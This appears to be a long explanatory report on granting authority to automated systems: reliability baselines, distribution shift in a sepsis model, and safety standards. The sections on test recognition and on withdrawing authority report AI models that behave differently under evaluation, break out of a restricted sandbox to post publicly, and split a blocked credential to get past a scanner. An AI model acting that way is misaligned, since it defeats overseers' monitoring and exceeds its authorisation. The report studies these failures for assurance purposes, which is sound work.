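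The average driver is an obvious baseline for a robotaxi, but the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA ran a headline calling the human bar "way too low". In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers*, the association's head made nearly the opposite complaint, that people expect autonomous vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the human record.

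Whether 64 crashes are enough to show that Waymo's cars crash less often than a human driver depends on how good that driver is. If a careful driver has half the average crash rate, or 2.03 crashes per million miles, Waymo's rate of 1.28 is still clearly better. If an excellent driver has a quarter of the average rate, or 1.02, the IIHS data can't show that Waymo does as well.

Drivers of modern cars are also a stricter baseline than drivers in general. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% less frequent than for drivers in general, and 90% less frequent than for people in the newest cars, many of which can brake or steer to avoid a crash. These figures imply that people in the newest cars had about a fifth fewer injury claims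 than drivers in general. Waymo easily beats both baselines, but a system with only 10% fewer injury claims than the average driver would be worse than giving people newer cars.

The most useful baseline for a decision about automation is what would happen without it. If a robotaxi replaces a tired driver's journey home, the average driver may be too strict a standard. A bus company should compare automated driving with professional drivers. The bank should compare its software with its own clerks on the same payments, and with clerks who use the software.

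A fixed limit is better where no human performance is good enough, or where no person does the job at all. It also doesn't loosen when human performance gets worse. Deaths per mile on U.S. roads rose in 2020 and 2021, and a robotaxi shouldn't become acceptable because human drivers started speeding. But somebody has to justify the number, and a very strict limit can rule out a machine that would save lives. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that even a moderately reliable robot could reduce the risk.

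### How often an AI agent has to succeed

For AI agents, the choice of success rate can change the result even more than the baseline does. METR, which tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In May 2026 its estimates for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview were at least 16 hours at 50% success but only about three hours at 80%. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the first figure is a rough minimum.

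A 50% success rate may be fine for a programmer who can test the agent's code and throw away the failures, but it is far too low for an agent that sends payments unsupervised. Even 80% is low for repeated work, since an agent with that success rate completes eight tasks in a row only 17% of the time. At 99%, it completes 100 in a row 37% of the time. Supporting a claim of 99% takes about 300 runs without a failure, and 99.9% takes about 3,000, which is a lot of testing when each run is a task that would take a person two working days.

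An average success rate also doesn't show how consistent an agent is. One agent with an 80% success rate might always succeed on four kinds of task and always fail on a fifth. Another might fail on any task one time in five. Telling them apart requires running each task more than once. The bank could safely give the first agent the four kinds of task it handles well, but it would have to check everything the second one did.

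### Estimating reliability state by state

*The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) proposes deciding separately for each "state" in a workflow whether an agent may act alone. A state combines the latest step with details such as the type of item, the amount of money, and whether a person or a computer acted. Records of 251,734 purchases by a multinational company, from order to payment, contained 42 kinds of step and 668 states.

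The agent must hand a decision to a person if any of three conditions holds:

- The records contain too few examples of the state. Pal and Bhattacharya mostly used a minimum of 50.
- The next step varied too much in the past. They measure this as entropy, which is zero if the same step always follows, one bit if two steps are equally common and two bits if four are.
- Too much money is usually at stake.

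A large dataset can still contain too few examples of some kinds of decision. The purchase data included almost 1.6 million recorded events, yet about 12.5% of decisions involved a combination of step and state with fewer than 1,000 examples. Because a purchase involves multiple decisions, the share of purchases completed without a person can be much lower than the share of decisions the agent can make alone. With the entropy limit at two bits, the agent could act alone on 72% of decisions, but only 50% of purchases would go through without a person. At 1.5 bits, these shares fell to 53% and 7%.

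To test the idea, Pal and Bhattacharya built a simple simulated agent from the first 80% of purchases and ran it on the rest. Whenever it was allowed to act, it chose the most common next step. At the two-bit limit, the agent's expected rate of matching what really happened, based on the records, was 67.5%, and its actual rate was 63.7%. The past frequencies were therefore a fairly good guide to this agent's performance. That performance was poor, with only 16% of purchases reaching the end with no human help and no mismatch.

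When people handled the escalated decisions, the share of purchases with no mismatch by the agent rose to 50%, with an average of 2.3 human decisions per purchase. The stricter limit raised the share to 56%, with an average of 3.0 human decisions. Both figures depend on the assumption that people never make mistakes. They also depend on counting an agent's step as correct when it matches the historical step and as an error when it doesn't, although a different step might have been equally good and the historical step might have been bad.

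The minimum of 50 examples is also weak evidence of reliability. Even if an agent had acted correctly in all 50, the 3/n rule would support only an error rate below 6%. And the examples show what the company's staff and computers did, which is little evidence of how a different agent would behave in the same state. An organisation could adapt the proposal by counting audited decisions by the agent itself. If a bank's agent has made 10,000 audited decisions without an error, but only 30 concern newly opened business accounts, its record supports an error rate below 0.03% overall and below 10% for those accounts. The bank could let it act alone on ordinary payments and require approval for the new accounts until it has a longer record with them.

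## Does tested reliability still hold when conditions change?

The bank's audits cover past payments, so distribution shift can make even a precisely measured error rate wrong for next month's.

### How a good figure goes out of date

Suppose 1% of the software's blocks were wrong in testing. The bank has since launched a student card, which now accounts for 5% of blocks, and 20% of those are wrong. The overall error rate is

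0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%

The overall error rate of 1.95% is nearly double the tested rate, but still just below the roughly 2% at which a clerk's approval began to pay for itself. A manager who looks only at this average would change nothing and would miss that the errors are concentrated among students, who receive only 500 of every 10,000 blocks but 100 of the 195 wrong ones. With the clerks from the earlier example, requiring approval for student cards alone would gain about €54 per proposal.

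The inputs have changed here because the software now handles a kind of payment that the test didn't include. If the bank had tested student cards separately, it could have put their new share into the formula and predicted the 1.95%. Without such a test, nobody knows about the 20% until someone investigates a sample.

The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change. A small grocery purchase may have been a reliable sign of a genuine customer until thieves began testing stolen cards in supermarkets. The payments look the same as before, but more of them are fraudulent. Adjusting for the share of each kind of payment doesn't help, because the error rate for each kind is out of date. The bank needs newly investigated cases to measure those rates again.

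Using the software can change conditions too. Thieves drop the tricks that it catches. If the bank records every blocked payment as fraud without checking, the next version will learn to repeat the last one's mistakes. The bank can keep a more accurate record by letting through a small random share of low-value flagged payments and seeing which ones customers dispute, although it has to cover any fraud among them.

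### A sepsis model in American hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of U.S. hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, much lower than its developer had reported. AUC is the chance that a random patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the model missed two thirds of sepsis patients. Epic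 disputed the study.

Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise. So a hospital that relies on a developer's figure has to check what the developer counted as a correct prediction, as well as which patients were in the test.

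COVID-19 changed the mix of patients in hospitals. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of patients with a sepsis alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The number of alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The study didn't measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct, since hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. But nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020.

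Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had tuned it. The new version performed better than the old one at every site, but its results still varied a lot between sites.

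| Health system | AUC, old version to new | Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate site (Michigan) | New: 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | New: 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | New: 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | New: 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the same sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, although nothing in the software was broken.

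Using the model may also have affected these results. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order them, which makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct. Sepsis rates stayed at their historical levels after the new version arrived, so a large effect is unlikely, but the hospitals had already been getting alerts from the old version, which may have raised those historical rates.

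Measured reliability also depends on whether a model is scored by patient or by prediction. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version without local tuning on 31,951 hospital stays. Judged by each patient's highest score, it had an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. When they checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, cut the AUC to 0.53. The hourly figures are closer to what nurses experience, so they are a better guide to whether nurses will keep reading the alerts.

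### Keeping software on familiar ground

Engineers have several ways to let software act alone only on cases like those it was tested on. Each method's guarantee depends on an assumption.

| Method | When the software acts alone | What it guarantees | Assumption that shift can violate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared operating conditions | In circumstances listed in advance | The tested error rate applies within the list | The list covers everything that affects errors |
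| Confidence threshold | When its estimated chance of being right is, say, at least 99% | At most 1% of its actions are wrong on average | The estimates are accurate |
| Out-of-distribution detection | When a case resembles the training cases | A chosen rate of false flags on familiar cases | Cases that cause new errors look unusual |
| Conformal prediction | When it can rule out all answers but one | The right answer survives in, say, 99% of cases | New cases come from the same source as old ones |

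Operating conditions are the easiest limit to explain and check. Epic advises hospitals not to use scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. At Michigan, this excluded 30% of sepsis cases, so the AUC of 0.82 doesn't cover them and someone else has to watch for them. Software can easily check whether a blood count exists. Before 2020, it would have been much harder to add the condition "no epidemic with similar symptoms", and harder still to have software check it.

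Chow's rule is a confidence threshold that relies on probability estimates that engineers fit to past cases. The software may put the chance of fraud at 99% for students' payments and still be wrong about one in five of them. The sepsis thresholds show the same problem, since a score of 30 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. Engineers can recalibrate the estimates, but only with recent cases whose answers are known.

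Out-of-distribution detection uses a separate measure of how unusual a case is. Suppose a detector flags 1% of ordinary blocks and 80% of student blocks, and clerks take over the flagged cases. The error rate among the remaining cases falls from 1.95% to about 1.2%. If the detector flags only 20% of student blocks, the rate falls only to about 1.8%. The bank can set the 1% in advance, but the share of student blocks flagged depends on how different the new cases look. The detector is nearly useless when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. For example, a thief who copies a customer's usual purchases looks less unusual than the real customer does on holiday.

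Conformal prediction gives a more exact guarantee. To keep the true answer with 99% probability, the bank takes 999 past payments whose true status it knows and scores each one, with a high score if the software gave the true answer a low probability. It sorts the scores and uses the 990th lowest as a cutoff. For a new payment, it scores "fraud" and "genuine" in the same way and keeps each answer whose score doesn't exceed the cutoff. If the new payment comes from the same source as the old ones, the score of its true answer is equally likely to take any of 1,000 places in the ranking, and the bank keeps that answer in 990 of them. The guarantee holds even with poor software, which will keep both answers more often and so act alone less.

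The 99% is an average over all payments. If only half of the payments are narrowed to a single answer, up to 2% of the decisions the software makes alone could be wrong, and the share could be higher for students. Once the source of the payments changes, even the average no longer holds. Statisticians have extended the method to changed inputs, but the bank must know how the mix has changed. Other versions adjust the cutoff after each mistake and can hold the long-run average, but they require the right answer soon after each decision.

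### Models that recognise a test

A large language model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose an AI agent exceeds its permissions in 0.1% of the tasks it identifies as tests and 2% of the others. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.29%. If it mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, the rate in use will be about 1.9%, more than six times as high. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 0.29% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the rate in use.

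Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of both and asked which were which. AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. The study measured whether models recognise tests, not whether they behave differently in them. It also assumed that the models answered honestly, which nobody has yet tested.

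A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used the internal signals of six models to distinguish test questions from ordinary chats. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions gave no sign that it had recognised the test. Test questions also differ from chats in subject and style, so the signals may partly reflect those differences.

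The evidence is mixed on whether a model's reasoning about being tested changes its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing this reasoning changed how often a model acted covertly. But it also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found at most small effects on the answers of several open-weight models. Other researchers alter a model's internal signals directly. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) argues that this may change how often a model refuses requests directly, rather than through its recognition of a test.

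Nobody knows how much to correct a typical safety score for the chance that the model behaved differently because it recognized the test. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being in a test too often. That decision seems right, since a score with an unknown error is weak grounds for granting authority. Testers with access to a model's internals may be able to do better. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal signals so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

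OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows that a perfect score can be hard to interpret. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026, the company built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported that its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, compared with 0% for Astra. But Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes acted outside its assigned task in simulated cyberattacks run by the UK AI Security Institute. An update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

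### Withdrawing and restoring authority

Before software gets any authority at a new site, the organisation can test it on local cases and then run it silently, scoring live cases without showing anyone the scores or acting on them. The sepsis model was running silently at Tufts when Tuttle and colleagues collected their data, so its alerts couldn't influence the diagnoses. Silent running doesn't show how staff will respond to alerts, and it is easiest before anyone depends on the system. The four health systems in the larger study couldn't run both versions silently because they needed the alerts to care for patients.

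Once the software is live, the organisation needs to monitor it for drift. Suppose the bank investigates 500 random blocks a month and raises an alarm if ten or more are wrong. If the true error rate is still 1%, there is about a 3% chance of a false alarm. But if student cards have raised the overall rate to 1.95%, the audit detects the change only about half the time. Auditing just 25 student blocks, with an alarm at two errors, has the same false alarm rate and detects the problem 97% of the time. The bank should therefore audit new groups separately, even if they are small.

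Investigations take time, so the bank can also watch for sudden changes in its inputs or in the number of blocks. Such alarms are fast, but they don't indicate whether accuracy has fallen, as the extra sepsis alerts of 2020 showed. They are a good reason to investigate and, if wrong actions are expensive, to require approval in the meantime.

It helps to decide in advance what will trigger withdrawing the software, who can order it, how the work will get done without the software, and what evidence will justify restoring it. Otherwise managers have to make these decisions when stopping is most inconvenient. At the 24 hospitals, alerts normally covered 9% or 10% of patients. A trigger at 12% would have gone off, on average, about a week before Michigan paused its alerts, so the nurses were nearly as fast as the trigger would have been. Triggers defined in words are harder to apply than numerical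 ones. Under its safety framework, OpenAI treats a model as a critical cybersecurity risk if, for example, it can build working attacks on unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, and people can disagree about what counts as "many".

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods, withdrew that access, and later restored it. In one task, the model was told to post its results only on the messaging service Slack. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment, then posted the results publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other people had already used the method in it. In another task, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential, so the model split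 the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. Existing tests had caught neither behaviour, and OpenAI paused access.

OpenAI then built new tests from these failures, trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that can pause the work. The monitor follows the whole sequence of actions because each step may look acceptable by itself. When the company replayed a small set of the failed situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and it restored limited access under monitoring. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

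Starting with a few monitored users made it possible to find these problems early. The case for restoring access is weaker, because OpenAI gave no catch rate and replaying old failures is weak evidence about new kinds. OpenAI also rated all the missed actions as low in severity, including a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop. That command did no damage only because it timed out. A bank that judged its near misses by what happened would underestimate C, the cost of an error.

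In September 2026 OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated model it had planned to release in October. The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws as FTC opens probe* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what it was authorised to do and for how it reported its work to users. Origo reports that OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to keep going when it met obstacles, and that some safety measures had got worse again after improving in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may still train later models from the same base.

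Before switching to a new version of its fraud software, the bank can run it silently beside the old one and compare their errors on each kind of card.

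## How do safety standards tie authority to the severity of failure?

Companies that make flight controls, car brakes or reactor shutdown systems usually have to follow a safety standard, whereas a bank can decide for itself how much evidence it wants before it trusts new software. To follow the standard, engineers list the system's functions, work out what could happen if each one failed, and rate the severity of the harm. The rating determines the assurance level, and a higher level requires stricter development and more evidence.

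Much of that evidence concerns how the engineers built the system, because tests alone can't show that failures are extremely rare. Engineers can use past failures to estimate how quickly hardware parts wear out, but software doesn't wear out. Its failures are "systematic", meaning they come from design mistakes and recur until somebody corrects those mistakes. The standards therefore require reviews, analyses and tests that are good at finding such mistakes, and they require more of these checks where a mistake could kill.

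### Industrial plants: IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, and standards for several industries build on it. It assigns each safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high, one of four safety integrity levels. Each level has a band of acceptable rates of dangerous failure. There are two sets of bands, one for functions that a plant needs at most about once a year and one for functions that work often or all the time.

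| Integrity level | Failures per demand (rare use) | Failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Suppose the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once every ten years. If a burst would kill people, the company might accept one every 50,000 years, so the valve may fail at most once in 5,000 demands, which is level 3. If a burst would cause only slight injuries, the company might accept one every 500 years, so the valve may fail at most once in 50 demands, which is level 1.

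Engineers can use data on similar parts to compare the valve's hardware with these bands. For software, IEC 61508 lists development methods and recommends them more strongly at higher levels. Following every method for level 3 doesn't prove that a program fails less than once in 1,000 demands, so for software the band is closer to a target than a measurement.

### Aircraft software: DO-178C

Aviation authorities accept DO-178C as a way to show that aircraft software is fit for use. It assigns software one of five levels, based on the worst effect an error could have on the aircraft and the people in it.

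| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Each condition in a decision, shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Each outcome of every decision |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 62 | Every statement |
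| D | Minor: slightly more work or some inconvenience | 26 | No set share |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | Nothing |

Suppose a program retracts the speed brake if the engines are at full thrust and the brake is extended. At level C, the tests must run the retraction command at least once. At level B, they must also include a case where the program does not retract the brake. At level A, they must show that each condition can change the decision while the other stays the same. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but it requires someone other than the developer to check 30 objectives, compared with 18 at level B.

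DO-178C doesn't assign a failure rate to any level. An aircraft maker may have to show that a system will fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours, but it can't use compliance with the 71 objectives as proof that the software meets that figure.

### Cars: ISO 26262

ISO 26262 uses three ratings for a dangerous fault in a car. Severity (S1 to S3) is how badly it could injure people. Exposure (E1 to E4) is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability (C1 to C3) is how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. The three together give a grade from A to D, with D the strictest, or "QM", which requires only ordinary quality management. For faults that could kill (S3), the grades are:

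| Exposure | C1: at least 99% of drivers can cope | C2: at least 90% can | C3: fewer than 90% can |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: very rare | QM | QM | A |
| E2: under 1% of driving time | QM | A | B |
| E3: 1% to 10% | A | B | C |
| E4: over 10% | B | C | D |

A fault that steers a car out of its lane at high speed is graded B if the driver has her hands on the wheel, because nearly all drivers could correct it. The same fault, with the same possible injuries, is graded D if the car is driving itself while she reads, because few drivers could react in time. In this example, giving the car more authority raises the grade by two steps.

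### Weapons and other military systems: MIL-STD-882E

The U.S. Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, explicitly grades software partly by how much authority it has. Tran, Tran and Tran (2022) call this feature unique to the standard in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*. The details below come from the current version, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which is a change to the 2012 edition.

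The standard has four categories of severity. An accident is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, significant irreversible damage to the environment or a loss of at least $10 million. It is critical if it could put three people in hospital, leave someone with a permanent partial disability, or cause significant but reversible damage to the environment or a loss of at least $1 million. A marginal accident could cause someone to miss work or a loss of at least $100,000, and a negligible one would do less harm than that. The catastrophic category is broad enough to include both an accident that could kill one person and one that could kill 300.

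For hardware, engineers combine the severity of a possible accident with its probability. The Department of Defense considers this unworkable for software because most programs are made for one application and have no past failures to count. For software, engineers instead combine severity with one of five categories for how much control the software has. This gives a criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 is the strictest.

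| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Acts, with no safe way to detect an error and step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Acts but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms, or displays a warning that an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Gives commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
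| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but no operator action is needed to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything that affects safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, developers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety tests. At index 2 they may skip the code analysis, and at index 3 they may also skip the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires nothing further.

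Suppose software on a ship looks for signs of fire in the engine room, which the crew can flood with carbon dioxide. The gas puts out the fire but kills anyone still inside, so releasing it by mistake is potentially catastrophic. The same fire detection program could have any of these roles:

| Design | Control category | Index | What developers must analyse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a probable fire, and an officer decides what to do | 4 | 3 | Requirements and architecture |
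| Prepares the release, and the officer must complete it | 3 | 2 | Requirements, architecture and design |
| Releases the gas after a minute unless a separate safety device stops it | 2 | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| Releases the gas at once | 1 | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code |

Changing the program from an adviser into an autonomous system therefore adds two kinds of analysis, but it doesn't require the program to be right more often. The second design belongs in category 3 only if it has independent backups, such as another fire detector, so an approval button alone isn't enough. The last two designs have the same index, although only one of them provides a chance to stop a mistaken release.

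A program that only gives advice may still need as much evidence as one that acts. The program could also miss a real fire. If the officer has no other way to learn about a fire and has to respond immediately, even the version that only displays a warning is in category 2, and its index is 1. Separate smoke detectors could move it to category 3, so the developers have to classify the software once for each hazard.

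### The right evidence or the right authority?

Such a table has an index for every combination, including autonomous control over something that could kill, so it isn't a rule for how much authority to give software. The developers of the fire system could do all the work that index 1 requires and have good reason to believe that the program will release the gas exactly when specified. But whether the ship should have such a system depends on how fast a fire would spread, how often people are in the engine room and how quickly the officer can find out whether they have left. Engineers will gather some of these facts when they analyse the hazards, but the standard has no guidance on how to weigh fire damage to the ship against a sailor's death from the gas.

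Under MIL-STD-882E, a programme that skips work the index requires must record the gap as a risk, but it can still proceed if a sufficiently senior official accepts that risk. For serious and high risks, a representative of the users must also agree. This leaves the decision to people who are accountable for it, which is sensible as long as they understand what the missing work might have found.

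The standards affect the choice of authority because analysing code costs money. A team short of money might add an approval step to the fire system to move it from index 1 to index 2 and so avoid that analysis. The step makes the ship safer if the officer catches the program's errors. If she approves whatever appears on her screen, the ship has a weak human check and software that was examined less carefully.

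### Credit for a person who steps in

Every scheme that lowers a grade because a person can intervene relies on a catch rate, although the standards seldom use the term. In the tank example, if an operator hears an alarm and relieves the pressure by hand nine times in ten, the valve has to work only once a century instead of once a decade. It can then be allowed to fail once in 500 demands, which lowers its required integrity level from 3 to 2. But if the operator responds only half the time, the tank will burst every 10,000 years on average, five times as often as the company meant to accept.

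By the 3/n rule, a carmaker would need about 30 test drivers, all of whom cope with a fault, to support a claim of 90% controllability, and about 300 to support 99%. ISO 26262 also assumes that the driver is fit to drive, which includes not being tired. That assumption is reasonable for someone who is steering but doubtful for someone who has been watching the car steer for two hours.

Aviation has relied heavily on safety credit for human intervention. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a May 2018 report to NASA, said that safety assurance for aircraft depended on automation handing authority to a human when something went wrong. Five months later, the first of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes occurred after the pilots failed to recover from an automation malfunction.

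The 737 MAX had a flight control function called MCAS, which moved the tailplane to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS used only one sensor at a time. Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it with their usual controls. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

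The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested its assumption by moving the tailplane in a simulator, but had not simulated the failed sensor. In the accidents, the false readings set off several other warnings, so the pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2020, a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator, compared with the four seconds assumed in official guidance.

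More thorough checking of the code would probably not have prevented the crashes, since MCAS worked as specified. Rating an MCAS failure as catastrophic could have prevented them, because aviation rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, and Boeing would have had to use more than one sensor. Boeing relied too heavily on pilots to handle a failure, which made a dangerous design look acceptable.

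When Boeing redesigned MCAS, it made the function compare two sensors, activate only once for each event, and leave the pilots enough control to overcome it. The U.S. regulator also required new training. These changes follow the order of priority that MIL-STD-882E recommends: remove the hazard, change the design, add protective features, add warnings, and only then rely on procedures and training. For catastrophic and critical hazards, developers should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. This is also a good principle for approval steps, which are procedures.

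The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) now applies similar caution to AI. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, it writes that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggests asking applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions (EASA, 2026). It sets a stricter condition for AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work. Such a tool needs formal approval unless somebody fully and independently verifies its output, in which case it may not need approval.

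### Does this work for machine learning?

The schemes assume that engineers can write down what the software should do and then check that it does. Engineers turn to machine learning largely where they can't do this. Nobody has a complete definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so developers train a program on examples. The ISO and IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), warns that a learned model will be wrong if its training data leave out important cases. More data on common situations can even steer the model away from rare ones that matter.

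Some of the old tests also become too easy to pass. A neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, so a few images may be enough to run every statement in it. But the network stores what it has learned in perhaps millions of those numbers, and running every statement does almost nothing to check whether the numbers are right.

Completing the work a safety standard requires doesn't establish a failure rate, even for ordinary software. But aviation has decades of experience with software developed this way, which gives engineers some reason to trust the process. They have much less experience with learned models. If a model keeps learning in use, the evidence also becomes less useful as the model's behaviour drifts from what they tested.

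A backup also adds less protection when both components are neural networks. ISO 26262 lets developers split a grade D requirement between two independent components, each developed to grade B, because both would have to fail for the requirement to be violated. But two networks trained on similar pictures may miss the same pedestrian, much as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs failed on the same inputs. A developer who wanted to split a requirement between two networks would have to show how often they fail together.

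The ISO and IEC report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted offers an example of how to sort these cases. It considers how developers use the AI and how well they can justify the technology:

- Class I technology can meet existing safety standards.
- Class II technology can't fully meet them, but developers can fill the gaps with additional methods.
- Class III technology has no known set of methods that would reduce the risk enough.

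Parts of one system can be in different classes. The program libraries that run a neural network may be in class I, while the learned model is more likely to be in class II or III. The usage levels distinguish between AI that can make automated decisions within a safety function, AI that only supports the function, for example by diagnosing faults, and AI that developers use only while building it. At the lowest usage level, the AI is outside the safety function and separated well enough that it can't affect the function. Existing standards are enough at this level, whatever the class, and the scheme allows a model to keep learning in operation only at this level.

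This classification has no axis for severity, so it can't replace the integrity levels. It is more useful for checking whether anyone knows how to produce the evidence a level requires.

### EASA's levels and limits

EASA also uses two scales for AI in aviation. One is the assurance level, which depends on what a failure could do, and the other is the authority of the AI:

| AI level | What the AI does | The person's role |
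|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | None in direct use |
| 1 | Supplies information (1A) or helps to choose an action (1B) | Decides and carries out every action |
| 2 | Can choose and carry out actions, in cooperation (2A) or collaboration (2B) with a person | Oversees the AI and can override it |
| 3 | Has full authority to decide and act | Monitors remotely (3A) or plays no part (3B) |

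The main division is between levels 1 and 2, where the AI starts to carry out actions. Approval and veto can both fall under level 2, because either the person or the AI may make the decision at that level. The level therefore doesn't specify what happens if a pilot fails to respond, so that has to be decided separately.

The two scales together determine which of EASA's objectives a developer has to meet, much as control and severity determine the index in MIL-STD-882E. But in its concept paper of March 2024, EASA at first limited models trained on labelled examples to parts that don't need assurance level A or B, so a failure of such a part could have "major" effects at worst. For models that learn from unlabelled data, the limit was level D. EASA's reasons were a lack of operational experience and of accepted methods for showing that models meet the hardest objectives. It also ruled out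 reducing the assurance level of any item within a machine learning component. Shared errors are a good argument for the same rule, though EASA did not mention them.

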